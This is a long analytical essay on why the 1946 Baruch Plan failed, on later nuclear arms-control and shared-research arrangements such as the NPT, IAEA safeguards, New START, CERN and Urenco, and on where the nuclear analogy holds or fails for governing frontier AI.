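In August 1945, ten months before Baruch's speech, Stalin ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway concludes from Stalin's later correspondence with his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, that Stalin also wanted to keep the United States from gaining politically from its monopoly on the bomb. Soviet diplomats therefore had reason to attack the American plan while offering a reasonable-sounding alternative.

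The correspondence shows that the Soviet position changed during the talks. In October 1946 Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, warned Molotov that their country seemed to oppose any kind of verification. Later that month, Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. On 7 November Molotov suggested that the Soviet Union propose permanent inspection bodies under the Security Council, and Stalin agreed two days later.

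The Soviet Union never offered the kind of inspection the Americans wanted. Its delegates later accepted periodic visits to declared plants, but not permanent inspectors in the country. Their proposals barely dealt with undeclared plants, which were the biggest worry for anyone who thought Stalin might cheat. The inspectors would also have worked under the Security Council, so the Soviet Union would have kept a veto over them. Holloway warns that Stalin and Molotov's attention to these details does not mean they thought an agreement was possible, or even wanted one.

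Stalin had security reasons to keep foreign inspectors out. If they had found Soviet atomic plants, the plants would have been easier to bomb, and some influential people in the West favoured bombing them. Several American generals argued for attacking the Soviet Union before it had a bomb, and in the same years the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, wanted the United States to threaten war. By January 1946 American military planners had listed 17 Soviet cities as targets for atomic bombs.

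Inspectors would also have seen how badly the war had damaged the Soviet Union. The historian Adam Ulam, whom Wu quotes, thought Soviet leaders regarded Western ignorance of their weakness as one of their greatest assets. Britain had refused inspectors in the 1930s for a similar reason. Stalin may also have worried about his hold on power. John McCloy, a member of Acheson's committee, suggested the plan might be a way to open up Soviet society, although Acheson discouraged the idea.

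In public, Soviet diplomats often objected on grounds of sovereignty. Gromyko called international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable" because it would allow foreigners to interfere in a country's internal affairs. It is hard to tell how separate this objection was from concern about military secrecy, since a foreign body running Soviet mines would also have learned military secrets. Skobel'tsyn expected any international authority to be American in practice.

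### Secrecy and the American lead

American officials would have had more reason to compromise if they had known how short their monopoly would be. Bush and Conant told a government committee in 1945 that the Soviet Union could build a bomb in three or four years. Groves, who had more influence, thought 20 years was more likely. The first Soviet test came four years after Hiroshima.

Secrecy helped Groves win the argument. He controlled most of the information about the bomb and could dismiss critics as uninformed. He was confident partly because of a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium, which he claimed in December 1945 covered 97% of output. He could not tell the public about it, and he underestimated how much uranium the Soviet Union could find for itself. Secrecy rules also kept Bush, Conant and the physicist Leo Szilard from making the opposite case effectively in late 1944 and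 early 1945.

The military did not know much about its own arsenal either. The planners who chose the 17 Soviet cities assumed they would need 196 bombs, far more than the United States had. Truman had been negotiating over the bomb without knowing how small the stockpile was, and he was visibly shocked when Lilienthal told him in 1947.

Ordinary Americans believed in an "atomic secret" that, if leaked, would let any country build a bomb. In September 1945 about 70% told pollsters they did not want to share it, although 90% thought other countries would soon have the bomb anyway. Scientists explained that the basic physics was already public and that the hard part was the industrial work, but they seem to have persuaded few people.

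In February 1946, while Acheson's consultants were writing their report, news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, and support for international control fell among officials and the public. That summer, Congress passed a law that ended atomic sharing even with Britain and banned exchanges about industrial uses until Congress was satisfied with international safeguards. Wu suggests that such precautions may have made other countries doubt that the United States would ever give up its monopoly.

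Some spies were very useful to Stalin. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had come to the Manhattan Project from Britain, passed information about the bomb to the Soviet Union. But the US government also released a good deal of information itself. In August 1945 it published a technical history of the project, with Groves's support, and the Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies in Russian. Secrecy therefore damaged trust between the two countries and did little to protect the US monopoly.

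### Supporters who could live with failure

Many of the people who drafted the Acheson-Lilienthal Report sincerely believed in it. But the plan also needed the support of officials who thought mainly about American power, and their support was weak. Zaidi and Dafoe describe several motives that had little to do with reaching an agreement:

- Byrnes set up Acheson's committee partly to keep atomic diplomacy under the State Department's control rather than lose it to Congress.
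- Some officials wanted to please a public that was afraid of atomic war, and to be able to blame the Soviet Union if the talks failed.
- Baruch and his advisers thought their plan was the most the United States could safely offer, and preferred no agreement to a weaker one, because they expected to stay ahead in atomic weapons for decades.

One historian whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite suggests that Baruch designed his plan as propaganda. His other motives, such as vanity and caution, explain his changes about as well. But he had little reason to seek a compromise, since he expected the United States to do well without one.

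Truman seems to have been interested in international control at first, but he had lost interest by the middle of 1946, as he became convinced that concessions would not restrain Soviet foreign policy. His administration then continued the talks mainly for propaganda, without expecting an agreement. The Soviet government was doing much the same, and also hoped to learn about the American programme.

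It is harder to tell whether Stimson's support was sincere. For much of the war he had wanted the Soviet Union to make political concessions in return for atomic information. In September 1945, just before he retired, he urged the cabinet to approach Moscow directly and offer to share the peaceful uses of atomic energy if the Soviets did not build a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe think retirement may have made this easier, because he could leave a legacy at little personal risk. But he had also become more worried about the bomb, and his change of mind may have been sincere.

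### Could it have succeeded?

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. Stalin was committed to building a bomb. American leaders thought they needed theirs and expected to stay ahead. The two governments could not find a sequence of steps that was safe for both, and they were also quarrelling over Poland, Germany and Iran. Better-informed officials or a more skilful negotiator could have removed some of these obstacles but not all. Success would have required much larger changes, such as Stalin dying in 1945, military equality between the United States and the Soviet Union, or far greater fear of an arms race.

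The best argument against this view is that the United States waited too long. When Bohr made his appeal in 1944, neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had a bomb to give up, and Stalin had not yet started his crash programme. An offer then would have avoided most of the problem of who should disarm first. It would also have shown Stalin that his allies were not planning to use the bomb against him. Instead, they kept the project secret from him, and he learned about it from spies.

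Oppenheimer criticised American diplomacy along similar lines. He accepted that Soviet refusal was essential to the explanation, but thought Americans should also ask why they had failed in something so important to them. According to Summerscales, he blamed the United States for relying on UN meetings with little diplomatic power instead of approaching Soviet leaders at the highest level. He also thought it contradictory to call for openness while guarding atomic secrets.

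In December 1945 the State Department drew up a more flexible plan, under which work on one stage could begin before the previous one was finished. This might have allowed the United States to give something up earlier. Byrnes took the plan to Moscow but left out important passages about the stages. Truman was upset and made him put them back.

Gromyko's explanation, given forty years later, also leaves some room for doubt. He was certain that Stalin would not have given up his bomb, but added that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons." If Stalin refused partly because he expected Truman to refuse, the two leaders may have been in a stag hunt, and a more convincing American offer could have mattered. But Gromyko may only have meant that both men wanted the bomb whatever the other did, which would make their situation a prisoner's dilemma.

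Blaming Baruch alone is less convincing. Summerscales reports that the Soviets were cautiously interested in the Acheson-Lilienthal Report and then rejected Baruch's version at once. His demands on punishment and the veto gave them an easy reason to refuse. But the original report would have given foreigners more control over Soviet mines than Baruch's version did, and international ownership was among the things Gromyko attacked most strongly. The original report also left giving up the American bombs until last.

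Zaidi and Dafoe are probably right about the second half of 1946, when both leaders had lost whatever interest they had and both bomb programmes were under way. Their argument is weaker for 1944 and 1945. An early approach would still have been unlikely to succeed, because Bohr had no method of verification to offer, Roosevelt was fighting a war, and Stalin deeply distrusted foreign observers. But nobody tried one, so the claim that it would have failed is a guess.

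Zaidi and Dafoe warn against concluding too much from the outcome, because the negotiations are a single case and one large shock could have changed the result. They recommend studying how officials formed their beliefs and reacted to events, since a single case contains many examples of both. The evidence on these is uneven, however, because historians know much more about what happened in Washington than in Moscow.

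## Which nuclear limits and shared projects did states accept later?

No government repeated the American offer of 1946. After the talks ended, states made narrower agreements that left nuclear weapons under national control. Some limited what a state could build or test, and others let several states share the cost and results of nuclear work.

| Arrangement | What states gave up | What they received | What stayed outside |
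|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), 1968 | The right to build a bomb, and secrecy about civilian nuclear material | Civilian technology and some assurance about their neighbours | Five arsenals |
| US-Soviet and US-Russian limits, 1972–2026 | Some missiles and warheads, and some secrecy | Similar limits on the rival | Warhead designs and battlefield weapons |
| US-British agreement, 1958 | Secrets about weapons | The ally's secrets and materials | Every other country |
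| CERN, 1954 | Money and scientists' time | Machines too costly for one country | Military work |
| Euratom, 1958 | Legal title to civilian bomb-grade and reactor material | A common market and common inspectors | Material for defence |
| Urenco, 1970 | Sole control of a way to enrich uranium | Shared costs and a European fuel supply | Enriching uranium for weapons |

### Counting uranium instead of owning it

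President Dwight Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in December 1953. He wanted the nuclear powers to put uranium from their own stocks into an international bank for peaceful uses, which would leave them less for bombs. They never deposited a significant amount. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which began work in 1957, instead promoted and inspected civilian nuclear energy. Article II of the IAEA's statute (1956) requires the agency to ensure, "so far as it is able", that its assistance does not further any military purpose.

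The agency's inspections, called safeguards, resemble an audit. A government declares its nuclear material and the design of its plants, and the operators record everything that enters or leaves. Inspectors check the records, weigh and sample the material, and leave cameras and tamper-proof seals behind between visits. They then calculate how much is missing:

*Missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock*

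If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg, ships 290 kg and ends with 508 kg, then 2 kg are missing. That is well below the 8 kg that the IAEA assumes could be enough for a bomb, so inspectors would probably attribute it to measurement error. The method is much weaker at a very large plant. If a plant extracts 8,000 kg of plutonium a year from used fuel, a 1% error could leave 80 kg unaccounted for, enough for ten bombs. Inspectors have to use cameras and seals to make up for some of that uncertainty.

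Inspectors who audit nuclear material don't have to guess what a government intends, a problem that had worried the American experts in 1946. Audits also reveal little of military value in a country without a weapons programme, because the basic design of a power reactor is not a military secret. But an audit covers only the material a government declares. During the 1980s, inspectors regularly checked Iraq's declared material at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, while Iraqi scientists did secret weapons work in other buildings on the same site.

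After the Gulf War of 1991, the extent of Iraq's secret nuclear work emerged, leading the IAEA to draw up an Additional Protocol in 1997. A state that accepts it must describe much more of its nuclear industry and let inspectors visit places where it has declared no nuclear material. Inspectors can wipe surfaces there for microscopic particles that may reveal uranium enrichment. The state may still cover equipment or keep inspectors out of some areas to protect secrets, as long as it gives them another way to answer their questions. Most NPT members have accepted the protocol, but the treaty does not oblige them to.

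### The bargain that left out five arsenals

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, which opened for signature in 1968, made inspection a duty for almost every country except those that already had the bomb. The text, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1967, which covers the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other member promises not to make or acquire nuclear weapons and accepts IAEA safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities.

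In return, Article IV recognises a right to civilian nuclear energy and commits members to exchanging equipment and knowledge. Article VI requires all members to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament but sets no deadline. The five nuclear powers gave up very little. They promised not to hand over weapons or help others to build them, which they mostly had no wish to do. They later let the IAEA inspect some civilian plants of their own choosing.

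States without the bomb accepted the NPT's unequal terms partly because the treaty restrained their neighbours. A country that did not want to pay for a bomb still had reason to worry that the country next door would build one. The NPT gave each some assurance that the other would not, whatever the five nuclear powers did.

Even states without the bomb may keep some nuclear material out of routine inspection for military use. Article III requires safeguards only on "peaceful nuclear activities", so a state may withdraw material to fuel a submarine if it makes an arrangement with the IAEA. The uranium in some submarine reactors is pure enough for a bomb. Negotiators left this gap because several countries wanted nuclear-powered ships and would not show inspectors how the ships worked.

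A member can also leave under Article X if it gives three months' notice and explains which extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 1993, after the IAEA asked to inspect two undeclared sites, but suspended the decision a day before it was due to take effect. It withdrew again in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. By then it had spent years learning to run reactors and extract plutonium, and the treaty had no way to reverse this.

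In 1995, members extended the NPT indefinitely, so states without the bomb could no longer press the five powers to disarm by threatening to let the treaty lapse. The members' review conferences have failed three times in a row, in 2015, 2022 and May 2026. In 2026, negotiators could not agree on a text even after removing a direct call for the United States and Russia to begin talks on new limits. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) attributes this failure to a deadlock over Iran. According to experts in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026), the treaty survives but with less legitimacy.

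### Alliances, pressure and suppliers

Nine states have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than many officials expected in the early 1960s. The NPT is only part of the reason. Many of the countries best able to build a bomb were American allies, including West Germany, Japan and South Korea. The United States promised to defend them, and those that believed the promise had less need for a bomb of their own.

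The same promise gave the United States a means of pressure, because South Korea and Taiwan could not easily refuse a country they relied on for protection. In the mid-1970s, South Korea was working towards a bomb and planned to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium. It cancelled the purchase after American officials warned that going ahead would endanger the whole relationship. Taiwan closed a large research reactor under American pressure in 1988, after an engineer who worked for the CIA exposed Taiwan's secret weapons programme.

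Alliances did not always stop states from building nuclear weapons, and were not always needed to stop them. Britain and France built bombs as members of NATO, and Charles de Gaulle doubted that an American president would sacrifice New York to save Paris. Sweden belonged to no alliance and had a serious weapons programme, but gave it up in the 1960s. The United States also sometimes put other aims ahead of preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. It cut aid to Pakistan in 1979 over the country's enrichment programme, then restored it after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan because it needed Pakistan's help.

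Written assurances are weaker than an alliance. Ukraine inherited about 1,900 long-range Soviet warheads, although Moscow kept control of the launch codes. Ukraine agreed to send them to Russia, and in 1994 Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. Whether Ukraine could have turned the warheads into a usable deterrent is uncertain, but other governments can see that the promise did not prevent the invasion.

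Export controls made the NPT harder to evade. Article III forbids members to supply nuclear material or specialised equipment to a state without the bomb unless the material will be under safeguards. In 1974 India, which had not joined the treaty, used civilian supplies to test a nuclear explosive. The plutonium came from a Canadian-designed research reactor that used American heavy water. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agreed on common rules for sales. Such controls delay a programme and raise its cost, but a determined state can often find a less careful seller or make the parts itself.

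### South Africa takes its bombs apart

South Africa is the only state to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. By 1989 it had six simple uranium bombs and was working on another. President F. W. de Klerk ordered them dismantled, and the country joined the NPT in July 1991. It did not publicly disclose the bombs until March 1993.

The threat to South Africa had shrunk by then, as Cuban troops were leaving Angola and the Soviet Union had lost interest in southern Africa. The government also wanted to end the country's isolation. It was preparing to share power with the African National Congress, and some observers suspect that it did not want to leave the bombs to a black-led government. Each of these was a reason to give up the bombs, so it is hard to say how much the offer of normal trade and diplomacy contributed.

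South Africa destroyed its nuclear weapons before inviting inspectors, so IAEA staff could learn nothing that would help an enemy disarm the country. The inspectors reconstructed the enrichment plant's history from daily operating records and compared the result with the uranium still in store, which South Africa retained under safeguards. Officials let them visit any site they asked for, including the former weapons buildings.

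That sequence made inspection much less dangerous for South Africa but harder for the inspectors, who had to establish that bombs they had never seen no longer existed. The inspections worked because the government wanted to be believed and, unlike Saddam Hussein's, did not obstruct the inspectors.

### Two rivals measure each other's explosions

The United States and the Soviet Union kept their bombs, so inspectors had to get much closer to things the two countries wanted to hide. In 1962 and 1963, they tried to ban all nuclear tests but could not agree on how many inspections to allow on each other's territory, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Testing and Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) Timeline*. The Americans wanted at least seven a year, and Nikita Khrushchev offered three. The two countries settled for a treaty that banned tests everywhere except underground,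 where an explosion was hardest to tell from an earthquake.

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the size of the Hiroshima bomb. It remained unratified for 16 years because the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about how to measure the explosions. Foreign seismologists could estimate an explosion's size from its shock waves, but the estimate depended on the rock at the test site. In a simple version of their formula, the recorded magnitude rises by 0.75 when an explosion becomes ten times as large. If hard Soviet rock added 0.3 to the magnitude by carrying the waves better, American analysts who assumed Nevada's rock would overestimate the explosion by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.75), or about 2.5, and mistake a legal test of 100 kilotons for an illegal one of 250.

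The United States preferred a method called CORRTEX, which needed a cable in a shaft a few yards from the bomb. The explosion crushed the cable, and instruments measured how quickly it shortened to determine the size of the blast. The Soviet Union had objected that this would let Americans close enough to spy on its weapons, as the Los Angeles Times reports in *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*. Private scientists arranged monitoring inside the Soviet Union sooner, using a less sensitive method. In May 1986, an American environmental group agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to demonstrate seismic monitoring there, as Cochran (1987) describes in *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project*.

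The two governments then agreed to test the methods together. On 17 August 1988, Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada, and on 14 September, Americans measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* credits these tests with making ratification possible in 1990. On the day of the second explosion, American officials, who were promoting their own method, CORRTEX, said the experiments had shown it to be effective and "nonintrusive" (Reagan Library, 1988). Both sides evidently took the risk of spying seriously, since a US National Archives list of papers given to the Soviet team includes an evaluation of an "anti-intrusion device".

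The experiment succeeded partly because its aim was narrow. Each side wanted to measure only the size of an explosion, which it could do without seeing the bomb's design. The exchange was equal, with one test in each country and both teams present each time. Neither country gave up a weapon or shared a method for building one.

Politics had also changed. Mikhail Gorbachev had been trying to improve relations since 1985, and the same cable probably would not have persuaded an earlier Soviet leader. American and Russian weapons scientists continued to work together for more than 20 years after the experiment, in civilian science as well as defence, according to participants quoted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *30 Years Since a Historic Breakthrough*. Neither government marked the experiment's thirtieth anniversary in 2018.

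### Limits on missiles, from SALT to New START

In 1972, the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union produced the first agreement to limit long-range nuclear forces. It froze the number of missile launchers, which each side could count by satellite, so neither had to admit inspectors. Both promised not to interfere with the satellites and other equipment the other used for monitoring. The agreement did not limit warheads, which satellites could not count, and both countries soon deployed missiles that carried several warheads each.

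Remote monitoring also caused arguments about secrecy. Missiles on test flights send data back to their makers by radio, and the United States intercepted these signals from Soviet tests. The Soviet Union encrypted more and more of the data. When Americans complained, a Soviet official asked them which data they could not pick up, according to a document released by the CIA. The United States refused to answer because that would have revealed the limits of its listening equipment. A state may have to hide how well it can check compliance with an agreement, as well as what it has built.

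The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 and the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) of 1991 introduced regular inspections. New START, in force from 2011, allowed the United States and Russia up to 18 inspections each per year (Outlook India, *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms*, 2026). It limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers.

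Inspectors had to count the warheads on a missile without learning how the warheads worked. They arrived at short notice and chose a missile. The hosts draped covers over the warheads, then opened the missile's nose. The inspectors counted the covered shapes and compared the total with the number Russia or the United States had declared. Each country let its rival inspect a working arsenal because the covers hid the designs, the inspections were mutual, and both had thousands of other weapons that no inspector could see.

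World stockpiles fell from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, according to *The End of New START*, a fact sheet from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American security organisation. The treaties caused only part of that fall. The end of the Cold War and the collapse of the Soviet Union also contributed, and the United States and Russia retired many short-range weapons without a treaty.

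Inspections under New START stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. In February 2023, Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's part in the treaty over American support for Ukraine, but promised to keep to its limits. American officials detected no large violation over the next three years, but without inspections they could not confirm that Russia had stayed below the warhead limit. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an assessment that Russia may have exceeded that limit slightly during parts of 2024. The limits seem to have roughly held for a while without inspectors, but confidence in them declined.

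New START expired on 5 February 2026. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Russia had offered to observe the limits for another year, without verification, and that the United States never formally replied. American officials wanted an agreement that also covered Russia's short-range weapons and China's growing arsenal. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's arms control chief, called a treaty with only one nuclear power "simply inappropriate", according to RFE/RL, a broadcaster funded by the US government.

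China refuses to join nuclear limits until the United States and Russia have cut their arsenals. Even if all three countries trusted the inspections, no fair limit would suit them all. The US government estimates that China has just over 600 warheads, less than half of the 1,550 that New START let the United States and Russia each deploy. A common limit of 1,550 would let China more than double its stockpile, while a limit of 600 would require deep cuts from the United States and Russia and almost none from China.

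There were still no talks in December 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). It calls the Shenzhen declaration by Trump, Xi and Putin useful but inadequate, and notes that the five NPT nuclear powers have held a formal dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on arms control.

### Allies that shared a bomb, then stopped

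The most important shared weapons project was the wartime one between Britain and the United States. In 1941 British scientists concluded that a uranium bomb could be built and told the Americans. When Roosevelt proposed working together that autumn, the British were slow to respond, partly because they thought they were ahead. A year later the Americans had spent far more than the British and had begun to withhold information, because they no longer expected to learn much in return.

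Churchill and Roosevelt restored the partnership at Quebec in August 1943. They agreed that their countries would never use the bomb against each other, and would not use it against others or tell any third country about it without mutual consent. British scientists moved to American laboratories, while Canada supplied uranium and housed a joint reactor project. In return for its place, Britain let the US president decide what commercial benefit it would get from the work after the war.

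The United States and Britain shared nuclear research while they had a common enemy and a deadline, but the collaboration barely outlasted the war. In August 1946 the McMahon Act, the American law that put atomic energy under civilian control, prohibited passing weapons information to any foreign country. Churchill and Roosevelt had secretly agreed in 1944 to continue the collaboration after Japan's defeat, but most members of Congress did not know this. The Act left Britain with no right to the results, although it had contributed scientists and ideas to the bomb.

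Early in 1947, British ministers secretly decided to build their own atomic bomb. Their scientists remembered a good deal from the wartime Manhattan Project, and Britain tested an atomic bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, Eisenhower wanted closer cooperation with allies. Congress amended the Atomic Energy Act in 1958 to permit sharing weapon designs, but only with an ally that had already made substantial progress on its own. That July, Britain and the United States signed an agreement that is still in force.

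The United States helped Britain after Britain had shown that it could manage without help. Sharing carried less risk by then because the British already had the most dangerous knowledge, and they now had ideas of their own to trade. France, also an ally, did not get the same terms.

The Soviet Union similarly changed its mind about helping China. In 1957 it promised its ally a sample atomic bomb and technical help. It sent advisers and equipment, but in 1959, as the two governments quarrelled, it refused to deliver the bomb. China tested its own in 1964, helped by what Soviet advisers had taught it.

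### CERN, Euratom and Urenco

European governments founded CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954. Its twelve founding members included neutral Sweden and Switzerland, communist Yugoslavia, and West Germany, which other members had fought nine years earlier. They pooled money to build particle accelerators that none of them wanted to pay for alone. Under Article II of its convention, CERN "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its results or make them generally available.

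The clause was easy to accept because high-energy physics needed few military secrets and no one could foresee a weapon coming from it. States did not have to give up a national programme to join, and Britain and France continued their bomb programmes at home while their physicists worked in Geneva.

Rivals took the same approach with ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France, which the United States, Russia, China, India, Japan, South Korea and the EU agreed in 2006 to build together. But politics can still affect a shared laboratory whose work is far removed from weapons. CERN ended its cooperation agreement with Russia in 2024 because of the war in Ukraine, though it kept its link with an international institute near Moscow where many Russian physicists work.

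Jean Monnet, the French official who inspired much of European integration, wanted members of the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) to use atomic energy only for peaceful purposes. French politicians and officers objected, because France was already preparing to build a nuclear weapon. France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed the Euratom treaty in 1957, and it left France free to build one.

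On paper, Euratom resembles the international authority that Americans proposed in 1946. Article 86 makes the community the owner of its members' plutonium and enriched uranium. But Article 87 gives whoever lawfully holds the material an unlimited right to use it, and the community owns only material under Euratom's safeguards. Article 84 exempts material meant for defence from those safeguards, so France did not break the treaty when it tested its first bomb in the Sahara in February 1960.

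While Euratom was taking shape, France, West Germany and Italy also secretly discussed developing nuclear weapons together. De Gaulle stopped the project soon after he returned to power in 1958, when France was close to having its own bomb and had little reason to share it.

The allies Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed in 1970 to develop gas centrifuges together through Urenco. These machines spin uranium gas very fast, which moves the heavier atoms outwards and leaves slightly more uranium-235 near the centre. Passing the gas through many machines produces reactor fuel, and passing it through many more can produce material for a bomb. The three governments therefore promised not to enrich uranium for weapons, accepted inspections and agreed to share the technology with others only if all three consented.

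None of the three states broke the agreement, but a subcontractor's employee took centrifuge designs. In 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined a Dutch engineering laboratory that worked for Urenco's Dutch partner. In 1974 he spent about two weeks at the enrichment plant in Almelo translating German documents about an advanced centrifuge. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with copies of designs and knowledge of which European companies made the parts. Pakistan used both to build its enrichment programme, and it tested bombs in 1998. Khan's network also sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

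Pooling was only one reason for the leak. Klaus Fuchs had passed secrets from a mainly American project, and Dutch authorities had chances to stop Khan. But a joint project has more sites, languages and contractors to guard, and a secret stolen from one partner harms them all. Urenco has since supplied centrifuges to plants in the United States and France as "black boxes". Customers can run the machines but cannot open them or learn how to make them, so they share in the product but not the research.

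### How well do the patterns hold?

States have generally pooled research when it was far from weapons, as with CERN and ITER, or when all the partners were allies, as with the wartime bomb project and Urenco. The joint work of American and Russian weapons scientists after 1988 is a partial exception, because recent enemies worked together on research close to the bomb. But much of that work concerned civilian science, measuring explosions and guarding nuclear material, and it took place while relations were unusually good.

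Being allies did not guarantee that states would share nuclear technology. The United States cut off Britain in 1946, the Soviet Union cut off China in 1959, and de Gaulle cut off West Germany and Italy. In each case the more advanced partner stopped sharing, as one would expect if governments care about relative gains even among allies. Britain's experience in 1958 suggests that states share more with a partner once it has less to learn from them.

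States have mostly accepted inspectors after giving up nuclear weapons, as South Africa did, or where the weapons were outside the inspected area, as in France. New START is the clearest exception, since Russian and American inspectors stood beside missiles that were ready for use. This suggests that rivals will open a working arsenal to inspection if the visits are mutual and reveal how many weapons there are but not how they are designed. The arrangement also depended on both countries having very large, roughly equal forces, and it lasted only as long as their relations allowed.

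Iraq and North Korea are a different kind of exception because both joined the NPT and admitted inspectors to declared sites, but worked on weapons elsewhere. A state's consent to inspection is therefore weak evidence that it has given up nuclear weapons, unless inspectors can also look for undeclared nuclear activity.

### Has any state handed over a working weapons programme?

No state is known to have voluntarily placed a working nuclear weapons programme under international ownership. Iraq came closest, but only because it was forced to. After Iraq's defeat in 1991, the UN Security Council required it to put all material usable in nuclear weapons under the exclusive control of the IAEA, which removed the material. Iraqi officials hid what they could. Iraq had not yet built a bomb, and the purpose was to end the programme rather than run it jointly.

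In other cases, states handed nuclear weapons or equipment to another government. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan sent their Soviet warheads to Russia, and Libya shipped its centrifuge equipment to the United States in 2004.

In the early 1960s, American officials proposed a Multilateral Force, a fleet of missile ships with nuclear weapons that NATO members would own jointly and sail with mixed crews. The United States would have kept a veto over firing and national control of most of its arsenal. An American destroyer sailed with a mixed crew as a trial. But the allies disagreed about the plan, the Soviet Union opposed any West German share in nuclear weapons, and President Lyndon Johnson let the plan lapse.

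Some reactor fuel is internationally owned. Since 2019, the IAEA has owned a store of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, and member states can buy from it if their normal supply fails for political reasons. The store holds up to 90 tonnes, roughly enough to fill one large reactor. The uranium would need much more enrichment before anyone could use it in a bomb.

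## Where does the comparison with nuclear weapons hold for AI, and where does it fail?

Nuclear history is good evidence about AI only where the two technologies give governments similar reasons to accept or refuse control. Many people assume they do. In February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) observes that the nuclear comparison has prevailed over dozens of others, including electricity and contact with extraterrestrials. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) found 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history.

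Zaidi and Dafoe listed the main differences in 2021, but parts of their list are now out of date. The table compares the features that matter most to a government deciding whether to accept international control.

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI in late 2026 | Does the difference favour control of AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | Governments | Mostly companies | Mixed |
| Scarce input | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Advanced chips | No, though chips are scarce for now |
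| Copying | Each bomb needs new material | Copying a file costs almost nothing | No |
| Visibility | Tests shake the ground | Large sites are visible, but their work is not | No |
| Civilian value | Modest | Large and growing | Mixed |
| Demonstrated danger | Two destroyed cities | Break-ins by AI agents, but no mass deaths | No, though less clearly than before 2026 |
| Harm to the builder from an accident | Serious but limited | Possibly unlimited | Yes, if leaders believe it |
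| Strategic value | Levels off | No obvious limit | Probably not |

### Companies and their secrets

Truman could offer to give up the atomic bomb because his government owned it. By contrast, companies built 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments built two, according to *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024). Poneman thinks it is already too late for governments to monopolise AI development (*Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, 2024).

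Governments still have considerable power over AI companies. In June 2026, a letter from the US commerce secretary led Anthropic to switch off two models for all its customers. A government with that power could probably make its companies obey a treaty. Unlike a nuclear power, it would also have no arsenal of its own to surrender, although its armed forces increasingly depend on the companies' products.

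In 2021, Zaidi and Dafoe described AI as more public and international than early nuclear technology. That is less true now, because leading companies use some models only internally, and OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to partners the US administration had approved. But Rendall and colleagues still see less secrecy and fewer controls than in the nuclear arms race, and anyone can download models that are only a few months behind the best closed ones.

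More secrecy makes control harder to agree on, because rivals cannot judge how far ahead a company is, and it may not protect the research. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks it "entirely possible" that the Chinese government is stealing American model weights, and that it may have better access to them than the US government has, though he offers no proof. If he is right, AI companies are repeating the American experience of the 1940s, when secrecy damaged trust but did not keep out Soviet spies.

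### Chips, copies and visibility

Nuclear weapons need fissile material and frontier AI models need advanced chips, and few countries can produce either. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* reports that Taiwan's TSMC dominates chip production and relies on machines from the Dutch company ASML, while Nvidia dominates chip design. The article nevertheless argues that AI has no real equivalent of fissile material, because smugglers get chips into China, Chinese companies may learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs.

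Nuclear technology can be smuggled, as AI can. Abdul Qadeer Khan's network, for example, sold centrifuge technology to three countries. Uranium is fairly common, and states mainly restrict the difficult industrial work of enriching it. Making advanced chips is a similar bottleneck for AI.

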